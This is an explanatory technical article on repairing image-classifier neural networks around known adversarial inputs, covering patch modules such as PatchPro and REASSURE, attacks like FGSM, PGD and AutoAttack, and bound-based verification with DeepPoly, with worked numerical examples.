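# Patch modules for repairing neural networks around known adversarial inputs, and how they compare with retraining

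## Adversarial inputs, robustness balls and the repair task

Neural network repair corrects known faults in a trained neural network. The faults discussed here occur in image classifiers, which can misclassify a picture after someone alters it too slightly for a person to notice. One kind of repair leaves the original network unchanged and adds a patch module, a small second network whose output corrects the original's output in a small region around the vulnerable picture. Chi, Ma and colleagues (2025) present a method of this kind, PatchPro, in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. They posted a first version in April 2024 under the name AdvRepair, revised it in February 2025 and presented it that May at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE).

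### Scores, margins and balls

A classifier with K classes is a function N that takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns K numbers, one score per class. Its answer, written C_N(x), is the class with the highest score. The margin of class a over class b is the difference N_a(x) − N_b(x). If y is the correct class, the answer is correct exactly when y has a positive margin over every other class, so the smallest of these margins decides:

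m(x) = min over i ≠ y of ( N_y(x) − N_i(x) )

Suppose a network scores a photograph of a cat 4.1 for cat, 3.6 for dog and −2.0 for frog. The margins over dog and frog are 0.5 and 6.1, so m(x) = 0.5. An attacker only has to close the gap between cat and dog, which a repair then has to widen again.

How far may the attacker move? The usual rule fixes a radius r and allows every number in the input to change by at most r. The resulting set is the robustness ball

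B(x, r) = { x′ : |x′_j − x_j| ≤ r for every coordinate j }

B(x, r) is a ball in the maximum norm, which measures the distance between two inputs by their largest difference in any coordinate, so the ball is a cube centred on x. An input x′ in the ball is adversarial if the network classifies x correctly and x′ wrongly. The network is locally robust at x if it classifies every input in B(x, r) the same way. When the network classifies x correctly, this means m(x′) > 0 for every x′ in the ball.

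Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. An image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 brings it into the range from 0 to 1. With r = 8/255, about 0.031, a stored value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values may change at once. Even among images that a file can store, each value has up to 17 options, so a single ball can contain roughly 10^3780 images, too many to check one by one.

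*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size w. An attacker who moves every input by r in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by r·w·n. This shift grows with the number of inputs, while the limit r stays fixed. For a CIFAR-10 image with r = 8/255 and weights averaging 0.1, the shift is about 9.6, far more than the margin of 0.5 in the cat example. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but the paper argues that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

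### Searching a ball, and proving it safe

The same paper introduced the simplest common attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It starts from the training loss L, a number that rises as the network does worse on the correct label, and computes the gradient of L with respect to the input. For each pixel value the sign of the gradient gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss. FGSM takes one step of full size r in those directions:

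x′ = x + r · sign(∇L(x))

For logistic regression, a two-class model built on a single weighted sum, this step finds the worst point in the ball exactly. For a deep network, it is a guess based on a straight-line approximation at x, though often a good one. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used it with r = 0.25 to raise the error rate of one multilayer network to 89.4%.

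Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many small ones. After each step, it projects the result back into the ball. For the maximum norm, this means resetting any value that has moved too far to the nearest permitted one. PGD usually runs from several random starting points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would seldom do much better, but granted that isolated points with a far higher loss could still exist.

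*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the classification. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

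A successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable, because anyone can check the adversarial input it produces, but a failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that an attack gives an upper bound on the smallest change that fools a network, whereas a security guarantee needs a lower bound. His example is a network that first rounds its input to a fixed set of levels. The rounding barely affects the classifications, but it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow. The network looks robust but is as fragile as before. This is called gradient masking, and a developer can introduce it unintentionally.

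Tests of published defences suggest that this worry matters in practice. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and measured their robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly even under attack. For all but one model, the result was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. One CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under the first version of PGD and zero under the second.

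A verifier computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs over a region of inputs. If its lower bound on m(x′) over B(x, r) is positive, the ball contains no adversarial input. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used a complete verifier, which, given enough time, always returns either an adversarial input or a certificate that none exists. For one MNIST classifier at r = 0.1, it found an adversarial input in the ball for 4.38% of the test images and certified the rest. Incomplete verifiers need less computation, but their bounds can be too loose to certify some balls that are safe.

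When a strong attack fails, that is some evidence of robustness. For one MNIST model that Croce and Hein tested at r = 0.3, a verifier had guaranteed a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack lowered the measured figure to 93.96%. The true value lies between these two, so the 96.38% reported in the original paper was too high. Without the verifier's guarantee, the attack result alone would not have shown how close AutoAttack had come to the true value.

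Verifiers can also be wrong, because they are software and can have bugs. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to contain 206 planted adversarial inputs that common attacks miss, then ran verifiers on them. Bugs in several leading tools led them to certify balls that contained a planted error. This doesn't show how often ordinary networks contain hidden errors, but it shows that a ball can survive the usual attacks and still be unsafe. The yearly competition for verifiers now includes similar instances, some with adversarial inputs that PGD has difficulty finding, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

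### What the repair has to achieve

Chi and colleagues start from a trained network N and n clean inputs x_1, …, x_n. For each clean input the developer also has an adversarial version a_i, which lies in B(x_i, r) and which N misclassifies. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments PGD supplied these adversarial inputs, n ran from 50 to 1,000, and the radius was between 0.05 and 0.3 for MNIST and either 4/255 or 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The task is to produce a network F such that

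C_F(x) = C_N(x_i) for every x in B(x_i, r) and every i from 1 to n

F should also keep N's accuracy on ordinary inputs and, if possible, resist attacks around inputs that were not used in the repair. The displayed condition is much stronger than correcting n mistakes, because it must hold at every point of n balls. The known a_i only show that those balls need repair. The PatchPro paper calls this "property-level" repair because it targets a property of a whole region.

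Each ball is centred on a clean input x_i whose correct label the developer knows, and the rest of the ball should get the same label. If the developer found a misclassified picture in a log without its original, they would know neither the right class nor where to centre the ball. Centring it on the adversarial picture a_i would be a poor substitute. If a_i sits at a corner of B(x_i, r), a ball of the same radius around a_i covers only half of the original ball's width in each coordinate and extends to a distance of 2r from x_i. The repair task therefore requires a list of clean, labelled inputs to protect.

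The condition also takes its target from the original network N, so F has to reproduce C_N(x_i), N's classification of the clean input. This is harmless as long as N classifies x_i correctly, as the definition of an adversarial input requires. If the list included a misclassified input, a successful repair would give the entire ball the wrong label.

Faced with such a list, a developer can do one of the following:

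- Add patches: keep all of N's weights and add the output of a small trained network to N's scores whenever a fixed test, the indicator, finds that the input lies in a repaired ball.
- Edit weights: compute changes to some of N's own weights that correct the listed faults, in some methods with a guarantee.
- Retrain: run further training, or start again, on inputs that an attack generates along the way, which can change every weight in the network.

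### Five measures of a repair

Chi and colleagues score every method on the same five measures. Below, ℓ(x) is the true label of x. D_g contains ten adversarial inputs from each of the n balls, all different from the a_i. D_t is a separate test set, with 10,000 images for each image collection. AA(F, B) is the set of candidate inputs that AutoAttack produces when it attacks F in the ball B.

- **Repair success rate.** RSR = (number of i with C_F(a_i) = C_N(x_i)) / n. This is the share of the known adversarial inputs that F now classifies correctly.
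- **Repair generalization rate.** RGR = (number of x in D_g with C_F(x) = ℓ(x)) / (size of D_g). It is the same share for the other adversarial inputs from the same balls.
- **Drawdown.** DD = (number of x in D_t with C_N(x) = ℓ(x) − number of x in D_t with C_F(x) = ℓ(x)) / (size of D_t). This is the test accuracy lost through the repair, in percentage points. A negative value means that accuracy rose.
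- **Defense success rate.** DSR = (number of i with C_F(x) = C_N(x_i) for all x in AA(F, B(x_i, r))) / n. This is the share of repaired balls in which a fresh attack on F fails.
- **Defense generalization success rate.** DGSR = (number of x in D_t with C_F(x′) = C_N(x) for all x′ in AA(F, B(x, r))) / (size of D_t). It is the share of test inputs around which a fresh attack fails.

RSR, RGR and DSR therefore concern the repaired balls, while DD and DGSR concern the test set. (The 2024 version printed the conditions for DSR and DGSR the wrong way round, so that they counted successful attacks. The formulas here follow the 2025 revision.)

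Of the three measures for the repaired balls, DSR is the hardest to satisfy. If a repair of 50 balls corrects all 50 known adversarial inputs and 450 of the 500 in D_g, RSR is 100% and RGR is 90%. But if the 50 remaining errors lie one in each ball, every ball still contains an adversarial input, and a good enough attack would reduce DSR to zero. DSR is also stricter because AutoAttack targets the repaired network F, whereas the inputs used for RSR and RGR date from before the repair. A proof that F meets the repair condition on all n balls would guarantee 100% on all three measures, provided that the labels of the x_i are correct. A DSR of 100% is not such a proof, because AutoAttack can miss adversarial inputs.

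DGSR compares F's answers under attack with N's answer on the clean image and does not use the true label. A test image that N gets wrong therefore counts as a success if F gives the same wrong answer on every input AutoAttack tries. So DGSR differs from robust accuracy, and it can be higher than the share of test images that F classifies correctly.

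## How patch modules are attached to a frozen network and switched on

A network repaired with PatchPro consists of the frozen network N, a stored list of clean inputs x_1, …, x_n and one patch module P_i for each of them. When an input x arrives, the indicator compares it with every stored centre, coordinate by coordinate. If x lies in the robustness ball B(x_i, r), the patch P_i runs and returns one number per class, which the repaired network F adds to N's scores. Let I_i(x) be 1 when x is in ball i and 0 otherwise. Inside the repaired balls, Chi and colleagues define the output as

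F(x) = N(x) + I_1(x)·P_1(x) + … + I_n(x)·P_n(x)

Suppose an attacker has altered the cat photograph so that N gives 3.5 for cat, 3.9 for dog and −1.8 for frog, and so answers dog. The altered picture is within 8/255 of the stored original in every coordinate, so the patch for that photograph runs. If the patch returns 0.6, −0.5 and 0.1, the totals are 4.1, 3.4 and −1.7, and the answer is cat again with a margin of 0.7.

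Inside a ball that overlaps no other, F is N + P_i, which is itself an ordinary network. A verifier can bound its outputs over that ball without considering the other patches, so PatchPro can train each patch separately. A developer who later finds another vulnerable image can add a patch for it without affecting the existing ones.

For an input outside every repaired ball, every I_i(x) is zero, so the sum is zero and F(x) equals N(x) exactly. Retraining can't guarantee this, because the weights it changes are used in every classification.

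The indicator also keeps every patch off for almost every new picture. A second photograph of the same cat, taken a moment later, would almost certainly differ from the first by more than 8 levels in at least one of its 3,072 values, so no patch would run and it would be as easy to attack as before. To protect such inputs, PatchPro adds an allocation rule that gives them patches trained for other balls, ten per input in the experiments. With this rule, F(x) can differ from N(x) outside the balls, and only testing can show how much accuracy the network keeps.

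### Three kinds of indicator

The 2024 version of the method, AdvRepair, allows the indicator to test something other than distance. For n balls and K classes, the options are:

| Indicator | Patch that runs for input x | Number of patches |
|---|---|---|
| Per ball | The patch of the ball that contains x | n |
| Per predicted label | The patch of the class that N ranks first | K |
| Per pair of top two labels | The patch of the classes that N ranks first and second, in that order | K(K − 1) |

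With 1,000 balls and ten classes, the per-ball, single-label and label-pair indicators require 1,000, 10 and 90 patches, respectively. Chi and colleagues recommend the per-ball indicator when the list of adversarial inputs is short and the label indicators when there are few classes. A network with 200 classes would need 39,800 patches for the label pairs. The label indicators apply to any input, so they need no separate allocation rule.

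Sharing one patch among too many balls can sharply reduce repair success. In the 2025 revision, a single patch for all the balls on CIFAR-10 achieved a repair success rate of between 8% and 18.2%, against 100% with one patch per ball. The single patch did little better than a network that gave the same answer to every picture, which would score about 10% on ten equally common classes.

The three indicators also differ in how much control they leave to an attacker. An attacker who must stay within B(x_i, r) cannot switch off that ball's patch, because the patch is on for every input in the ball. The two label indicators depend on N's ranking of the classes, which the attack changes. If N classifies the altered cat picture as a dog, the per-label indicator runs the dog patch, which was trained to keep dogs classified as dogs. The pair indicator runs the patch for dog and cat, in that order,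 when the picture needs the one for cat and dog. An attacker can also change which pair patch runs while cat stays in first place, by moving a different class into second.

Chi and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that N classifies x correctly, which amounts to choosing the patch from the clean picture. A deployed classifier often receives only the altered picture, so they suggest adding a separate detector that recognises adversarial inputs by sampling and recovers the correct class with high probability. An adversary could then attack the detector too.

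In their tests on a small MNIST network with 200 balls of radius 0.3, AutoAttack failed in 97.5% of the balls with small per-label patches and in 100% with small per-ball patches. These scores may be weak evidence of resistance to attacks on the switch. In the paper, patches for inputs outside the repaired balls are chosen once, from the clean picture, and stay fixed throughout that picture's robustness ball. If the label patches were also fixed this way during the evaluation, AutoAttack could not have changed which patch ran. Even an attack aimed at the switch might miss the weakness if it relied on gradients, because the jump from one patch to another causes gradient masking.

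Outside the repaired balls, per-ball patches sometimes did much better than per-label ones. With 50 balls on the same network and radius, small per-ball patches had a defense generalization success rate of 86.4%, compared with 44.6% for small per-label patches. Chi and colleagues suggest that specialised patches are more effective. But on a convolutional MNIST network, the difference almost disappeared.

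### At the edge of a ball

Each ball's indicator switches its patch fully on or off, so the output of F jumps at the edge of the ball. Without an allocation rule, the output jumps by the full correction, P_i(x).

With r = 8/255, an attacker can start from a known adversarial picture in which some value has already moved by 8 levels and move that value by one more. The new picture looks the same but lies outside the ball, so the patch stops running and N very probably makes its old error again. This doesn't violate the repair condition, which covers only inputs up to r, but it makes the limit on r matter more than it would for a network without a switch. If a continuous network has a positive margin everywhere in a ball, edge included, the margin stays positive for at least some distance beyond it, whereas a patched network can lose its protection at the next pixel level. The allocation rule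 may reduce this problem, since an input just outside the ball can receive other patches, but no proof covers them there.

### Where balls overlap

Two balls of radius r overlap when their centres differ by at most 2r in every coordinate. An input in the overlap triggers both patches, and F adds both corrections.

If two balls overlap and their centres have different labels, no network can meet the repair conditions for both. One condition requires every input in the overlap to be classified as a cat, for example, and the other requires a dog. The developer has to reduce the radius or remove one of the centres from the set of inputs to repair.

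Overlaps between balls with different labels should be rare at the radii used in the experiments. For MNIST the largest radius was 0.3, so two balls can overlap only if no pixel differs by more than 0.6. Ink is close to 1 and blank paper is 0, so a single pixel that is inked in one image and blank in the other keeps the balls apart. Images of two different digits will nearly always have such a pixel. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, two balls can overlap only if no colour value differs by more than 16 of the 255 levels, which should be rare for photographs of different objects. A program can check every pair before the repair starts, since a list of 1,000 centres has only 499,500 pairs. The most likely conflict is a picture that appears twice in the list with different labels.

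Overlaps between balls with the same label look harmless, because both patches favour the same class. Yet separate proofs for the two patches do not cover their sum. Write M for the margin of the correct class over one particular rival. Then, at any input in the overlap,

M(N + P_i + P_j) = M(N + P_i) + M(N + P_j) − M(N)

The proofs guarantee that the first two terms on the right are positive. If N ranks the rival above the correct class, M(N) is negative and the total is positive, so the error stays corrected. If N already classified the input correctly by a wide margin, the total can be negative. Suppose M(N) is 2 and each patch alone reduces it to 0.5, which both proofs allow. Together the patches reduce it to −1, so the patched network misclassifies an input that N classified correctly.

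A simple remedy is to run only one of the matching patches, such as the first in the list. Each patch's proof covers its whole ball, including the overlap, so any matching patch gives a proven answer there.

### REASSURE: a correction for one linear region

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) introduced REASSURE, an earlier kind of patch that inspired AdvRepair. REASSURE also leaves N's weights unchanged and adds the output of a second network, but it finds the correction by solving an optimisation problem instead of by training. In REASSURE, the shape of the repaired area comes from the network, whereas PatchPro's developer chooses a ball.

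REASSURE works on networks whose neurons use the ReLU function. Each neuron computes a weighted sum z, then outputs z if it is positive (the neuron is on) or 0 otherwise (the neuron is off). As long as every neuron keeps its state, the whole network is an affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The inputs that share one pattern of on and off neurons form a linear region. Each neuron's state gives one linear inequality that inputs in the region must satisfy, so the region is convex with flat faces. To find the region containing a faulty input, REASSURE runs the input through the network, records each neuron's state and writes down the corresponding inequalities.

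Fu and Li illustrate the method with a network of two neurons. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, its output should lie between 0 and 2, and it computes

y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

At (0.9, 0.9) both neurons are on and the output is 2.6, which is too high. The network computes the affine function 3x₁ + x₂ − 1 wherever both neurons are on. This region has four corners, (1, 0), (1, 1), (0.5, 1) and (0.2, 0.4), where the outputs are 2, 3, 1.5 and 0.

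REASSURE looks for an affine correction p(x) that brings the output into the permitted range everywhere in the region while keeping the largest value of |p(x)| as small as possible. An affine function on a convex body takes its extreme values at the corners, so it is enough to check those. The output at (1, 1) has to fall by at least 1, so no valid correction can have a largest value below 1. One that achieves this is

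p(x) = 0.25 − 1.25x₁

The corner outputs become 1, 2, 1.125 and 0, all within the range. (The paper prints a different correction, −½x₁ − ½x₂. It would push the output at (0.2, 0.4) down to −0.3, which breaks the requirement.)

This is a linear program because the goal and the constraints are both linear in the coefficients of p, which are the quantities to choose. Since a region in many dimensions can have an exponential number of corners, Fu and Li use linear programming duality to write an equivalent problem in terms of the region's faces. The problem always has a solution because N is affine on the region, so subtracting N's output and adding any permitted constant gives an affine correction that satisfies the requirement. For a classifier, the requirement is that the correct class score at least as high as every other.

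The correction p would change the output everywhere if REASSURE simply added it to N. A second component, the support network, confines it to the region. Write each face of the region as an inequality a·x ≤ b, and let t = b − a·x be the room left before x crosses that face. The support network first computes, for each face,

g(t) = ReLU(γt + 1) − ReLU(γt)

This is 1 as long as x is on the correct side of the face, and it falls linearly to 0 when x has crossed the face by 1/γ, so a larger γ makes the fall steeper. For a region with k faces, the support network adds the k values, subtracts k − 1 and replaces a negative result with 0. Its output G(x) is therefore 1 inside the region and 0 once x has crossed any face by 1/γ or more.

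The last step combines the two components:

h(x) = ReLU(p(x) − K(1 − G(x))) − ReLU(−p(x) − K(1 − G(x)))

K is an upper bound on |p(x)| over all permitted inputs. Inside the region, the support network's output G(x) is 1, so h(x) = p(x). Further out, h(x) is p(x) moved towards zero by K(1 − G(x)), stopping at zero. In the example K = 1, so if p(x) = −0.875 and G(x) = 0.5, the correction h(x) is −0.375. Where G(x) = 0, h(x) is also 0, because K is at least |p(x)|.

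The repaired network N + h is therefore an ordinary ReLU network with a continuous output. Fu and Li prove that if γ is large enough, the output does not change in any region that does not touch the repaired one, and any neighbouring region that met the requirement before the repair still meets it. They also prove that no other repair that is affine on the region has a smaller maximum change.

A gradual transition would not fully solve the problem at the edge of PatchPro's balls. A developer could build a support network for a ball, since it is also a convex body with flat faces (6,144 of them for a CIFAR-10 image). With γ = 255, the patch would fade to nothing within one pixel level. The output would then be continuous, but image files store only whole levels, and the first level outside the ball would receive no correction. A slower fade would reach further out, but the proof for the ball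 would not cover the partly corrected inputs there.

Neighbouring linear regions share a face, and adding both regions' full corrections there would overcorrect. In REASSURE, Fu and Li avoid this by putting the regions in order. They apply p_1 to all of them, p_2 − p_1 to all but the first, p_3 − p_2 to the third and later ones, and so on. For an input in region 3, the sum is p_1 + (p_2 − p_1) + (p_3 − p_2) = p_3. On a shared face, the correction for the later region applies.

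In a test on a small aircraft collision-avoidance network with three inputs, REASSURE repaired 87 faulty linear regions in about 2.5 seconds. None of 79 correct regions in a mirror-image situation became faulty, and accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%. The repair added an average of about 66 parameters per region, or roughly 5,700 in total, nearly twice the original network's count of about 3,000.

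### Patches as a look-up table

A repair that changes the output only near listed inputs risks becoming a look-up table, which stores the right answers to known cases and helps with nothing else. Fu and Li's MNIST results closely fit this description. They repaired the network on misclassified test images, then measured accuracy on the same test set. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 98.0% before repair, and 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% and 99.0% after repairs of 10, 20, 50 and 100 images. To the precision of these figures, each gain matches the number of repaired images. The patches did no measurable harm elsewhere, but they didn't correct other mistakes either.

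In experiments by Chi and colleagues, REASSURE often failed to correct other adversarial inputs in the same ball as a known one. With 200 balls on the small MNIST network, it corrected every known adversarial input, but its repair generalization rate was only 8.5% at r = 0.05 and 1.4% at r = 0.1. In both cases, AutoAttack found an adversarial input in every ball. Across all MNIST settings REASSURE completed, the repair generalization rate ranged from 0.3% to 50.9%.

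A ball around an image can contain very many linear regions, and REASSURE repairs only the ones that contain the listed inputs. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of REASSURE and two other provable methods. These methods need every neuron to keep the same state throughout the area under repair, so to cover a larger area they have to go through all the patterns of neuron states or all the corners. The dual form of REASSURE's linear program removes the need to list corners, but not the need to find every faulty region in the ball. That was feasible on the collision-avoidance network, which has three inputs and 125 hidden neurons, but an MNIST image has 784 inputs.

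PatchPro avoids this count because its verifier bounds the output over the whole ball at once, however many linear regions the ball contains. It can therefore protect against attacks that nobody has listed. But without the allocation rule, it is still a look-up table in which each entry covers a whole ball, so a new photograph has no matching entry.

### Switches that test internal activations

A switch can also test activations, the numbers that neurons inside the network compute, instead of pixels. One version of Fu and Li's REASSURE does this by treating the activations at a hidden layer as the input and building the patch for the remaining layers. This makes the linear program much smaller, and two pictures with quite different pixels may share a correction if their activations are similar.

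A patch that starts at a hidden layer can also change the network's outputs for ordinary pictures. The guarantee that distant inputs keep their old outputs then applies only to inputs with distant activations, and pictures with very different pixels may have similar activations. Fu and Li tested this on a version of AlexNet, an image classifier, cut down to ten classes, with a patch that started at the third-last hidden layer. The faulty inputs came from ImageNet-A, a collection separate from the validation images used to measure accuracy. The network classified 83.1% of the validation images correctly before the repair, and 82.5%, 81.3% and 81.3% after repairs of 10, 20 and 50 inputs, a drop of up to 1.8 percentage points.

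If the switch tests activations, an attacker may also be able to keep it off by making small changes to the pixels that move the activations out of the region where it turns on. To rule this out, a developer would have to prove that the switch stays on for every input in the ball, whereas a switch that tests the pixels does so by definition.

For large networks, Chi and colleagues feed the patch the activations of the second-to-last layer, but the indicator still compares pixels with the stored centres. Two balls with different labels can then produce overlapping activations without a conflict, because the indicator selects a different patch for each.

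## Training a patch until a verifier proves the ball safe

PatchPro trains a patch against a verifier. At each step, the verifier computes an upper bound on how far each wrong class could outscore the right one anywhere in the ball, and training changes the patch to lower these bounds until they are all negative. A patch trained instead on adversarial inputs that an attack finds in the ball might fail on inputs that the attack missed.

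The verifier must be fast enough to run at every training step, and its bounds must have a gradient with respect to the patch's weights. Chi and colleagues use DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019).

### How DeepPoly bounds a network

The simplest way to bound a network's outputs over a ball is interval arithmetic. It starts with the range of each pixel, computes the range of each neuron in the first layer, and continues layer by layer. This is fast, but it ignores that neurons share inputs. If a number a lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts a − a between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Such errors build up over the layers, and the final bounds can be too wide to prove anything.

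DeepPoly keeps more information. For each neuron it stores a numerical lower and upper bound, plus two linear functions of earlier neurons: one that never exceeds the neuron's value and one that never falls below it. A weighted sum is already linear, so both functions equal the sum itself. The approximation enters at the ReLU, which turns a weighted sum z into max(0, z). If DeepPoly has found that z lies between l and u, there are three cases:

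- If l ≥ 0, the output is exactly z.
- If u ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the graph of the ReLU bends inside the range, and DeepPoly encloses it between two straight lines.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For z between −1 and 3, this line is 3(z + 1)/4. It is exact at both ends and furthest off at the bend, where it gives 0.75 instead of 0.

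For the lower line, DeepPoly chooses between 0 and z, since neither ever exceeds ReLU(z). It takes the one that leaves the smaller area between it and the upper line. Here the area is 6 with the line 0 and 2 with the line z, so DeepPoly takes z. This makes the neuron's lower bound −1, even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Keeping both lower lines would give a tighter approximation, but a sum of p such neurons with positive weights would have 2^p lower bounds, so Singh and colleagues allow only one.

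To bound a later neuron, DeepPoly replaces every earlier neuron in its formula with a linear bound, and repeats this until only the network's inputs are left. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line wherever a neuron has a positive coefficient and the lower line wherever the coefficient is negative. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose two inputs lie between −1 and 1. One of its neurons computes

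s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Both ReLUs receive values between −2 and 2, so interval arithmetic bounds each by 2 and s by 4. DeepPoly uses the upper line z/2 + 1 for each of them:

s ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The bound improves because x₂ cancels. It is still loose, since the true maximum of s is 2.

DeepPoly proves that the first class wins for every permitted input by bounding the difference between the network's two scores directly. Both scores include the output of the same hidden neuron, which also cancels here, and the difference lies between 1 and 4. Bounding each score separately would not prove this, because the first lies between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2, and those ranges overlap.

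Each substitution replaces a neuron with an expression that is never too small for an upper bound or too large for a lower bound, so the result is a valid bound for the whole ball. The implementation by Singh and colleagues also accounts for floating-point rounding errors, which some earlier verifiers did not.

### From the bound to a loss

Let y be the right class for the ball B(x_i, r), and let F = N + P_i be the network with the patch switched on. For each wrong class k, DeepPoly produces a linear function that bounds the lead of k over y:

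F_k(x) − F_y(x) ≤ α_k·x + β_k for every x in B(x_i, r)

The right-hand side is a weighted sum plus a constant, so it is largest when every coordinate moves by r in the direction of its coefficient's sign, as in FGSM. This gives the worst-case bound

U_k = α_k·x_i + r·(|α_k1| + … + |α_kd|) + β_k

PatchPro's loss is the sum of these bounds over the wrong classes, with negative ones counted as zero:

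L = sum over k ≠ y of max(U_k, 0)

If L = 0, no U_k is positive, which proves that no wrong class scores higher than y anywhere in the ball. An ordinary training loss can't prove this, because it is an average over examples and doesn't guarantee anything about the inputs between them.

Zero loss guarantees only that F_k(x) ≤ F_y(x), while local robustness requires the right class to score strictly higher. Chi and colleagues treat zero loss as sufficient in their theorem, but if U_k is exactly 0, the two classes could tie at some point. A developer can close this small gap by checking that every U_k is negative, or by training on max(U_k + 0.001, 0), which is zero only when F_y(x) exceeds F_k(x) by at least 0.001.

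Because DeepPoly is incomplete, a repair may have succeeded even if its loss never reaches zero, as Chi and colleagues point out.

Training on a verifier's worst case predates PatchPro. In *ART*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured the greatest distance between the outputs a network might produce and the outputs a rule permits, and trained the network until that distance was zero. ART changes all of the network's weights and combines this loss with an ordinary accuracy loss. Other certified training methods do much the same. PatchPro's verifier bounds N and the patch together, but the gradient step changes only the patch, so PatchPro needs no accuracy loss to protect N.

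### A repair in one step

Take a network with two inputs and two scores:

N₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and N₂ = x₁ + x₂

The ball has its centre at (0.6, 0.2) and a radius of 0.1. At the centre the scores are 1.0 and 0.8, so class 1 is the right class. The lead of class 2 is

N₂ − N₁ = −x₁ + 2x₂

This is −0.2 at the centre. The coefficients have sizes 1 and 2, so the lead can rise by up to 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 within the ball, which gives U = 0.1. The worst point is (0.5, 0.3), where the scores are 0.7 and 0.8, so the network misclassifies it. The network has no ReLUs, so the bound is exact.

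The patch is a single linear layer with two weights and a bias for each class, all initially zero. The gradient of the loss depends on the worst point. For class 2 it is 0.5 and 0.3 for the weights and 1 for the bias, and for class 1 it is the same with the signs reversed. A gradient step of size 0.1 subtracts a tenth of these values:

P₁ = 0.05x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.1
P₂ = −0.05x₁ − 0.03x₂ − 0.1

With the patch added, the lead of class 2 becomes

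F₂ − F₁ = −1.1x₁ + 1.94x₂ − 0.2

The worst point is still (0.5, 0.3), but the lead there is now −0.55 + 0.582 − 0.2 = −0.168. This bound is negative, which proves the whole ball safe after one step. The scores at the previously misclassified point are now 0.834 and 0.666.

The bound fell by 0.268, of which the biases contributed 0.2 and the weights 0.068. The biases alone would have lowered it to −0.1, enough to prove the ball safe, but the weights alone would have lowered it only to 0.032, which is too high for a proof.

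### Splitting a ball that resists proof

Deep networks have many ReLUs, and the bound on a whole ball may stay positive even when the ball is safe. PatchPro then cuts the ball into smaller regions. For each patch it keeps a list of regions to prove, which at first contains only the ball itself, and repeats the following steps:

1. Add up the losses of all regions on the list and take up to 10 gradient steps on the patch's weights, with a learning rate of 10. If the total reaches zero, the patch is finished.
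2. Otherwise, rank the regions that still have a positive loss and select the worst, up to 800 of them.
3. Cut each selected region in half along one coordinate and replace it on the list with the two halves.
4. Return to step 1, keeping the patch's current weights.

PatchPro stops when every patch is finished or after 25 rounds. If any patch is still unfinished, it returns the repaired network without an overall guarantee, although the proofs for the finished patches still hold.

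If the verifier proves the patch safe on every region, the patch is safe on the whole ball, because the regions cover the ball. The cuts exist only during training and do not change the indicator.

PatchPro takes the idea of splitting the input region from ART. Lin and colleagues demonstrate it with a toy network for a car that decides whether to report or ignore an object, based on the object's speed and direction. The car must report any object ahead that is stationary or approaching. Over all the inputs covered by this rule, interval arithmetic showed that the score for "ignore" could exceed the score for "report" by at most 11.875. When the region was cut into quarters, once along each coordinate, the largest bound in any quarter was 9.125. The true maximum is 6.375, so splitting had reduced the overestimate. ART then alternated between splitting and training, and after 11 iterations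 it had proved the rule on all 76 regions.

Cutting the ball into smaller regions tightens the bounds because fewer ReLUs can bend inside each region, and the lines bounding those that do are closer together. Cutting doesn't help when a bound is already exact. In the two-score example, some region always contains the point (0.5, 0.3), so the largest bound stays at 0.1 however many cuts are made, and only changing the patch can lower it.

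### Choosing where to cut

For each coordinate j, PatchPro computes a score:

score_j = (slope of the loss along coordinate j) × (width of the region along j)

It cuts along the coordinate with the highest score. All sides of the original ball have the same width, so the first cut is along the coordinate with the steepest slope. This halves the width of that side, and also its score if the slope stays the same, so the next cut may be along a different coordinate.

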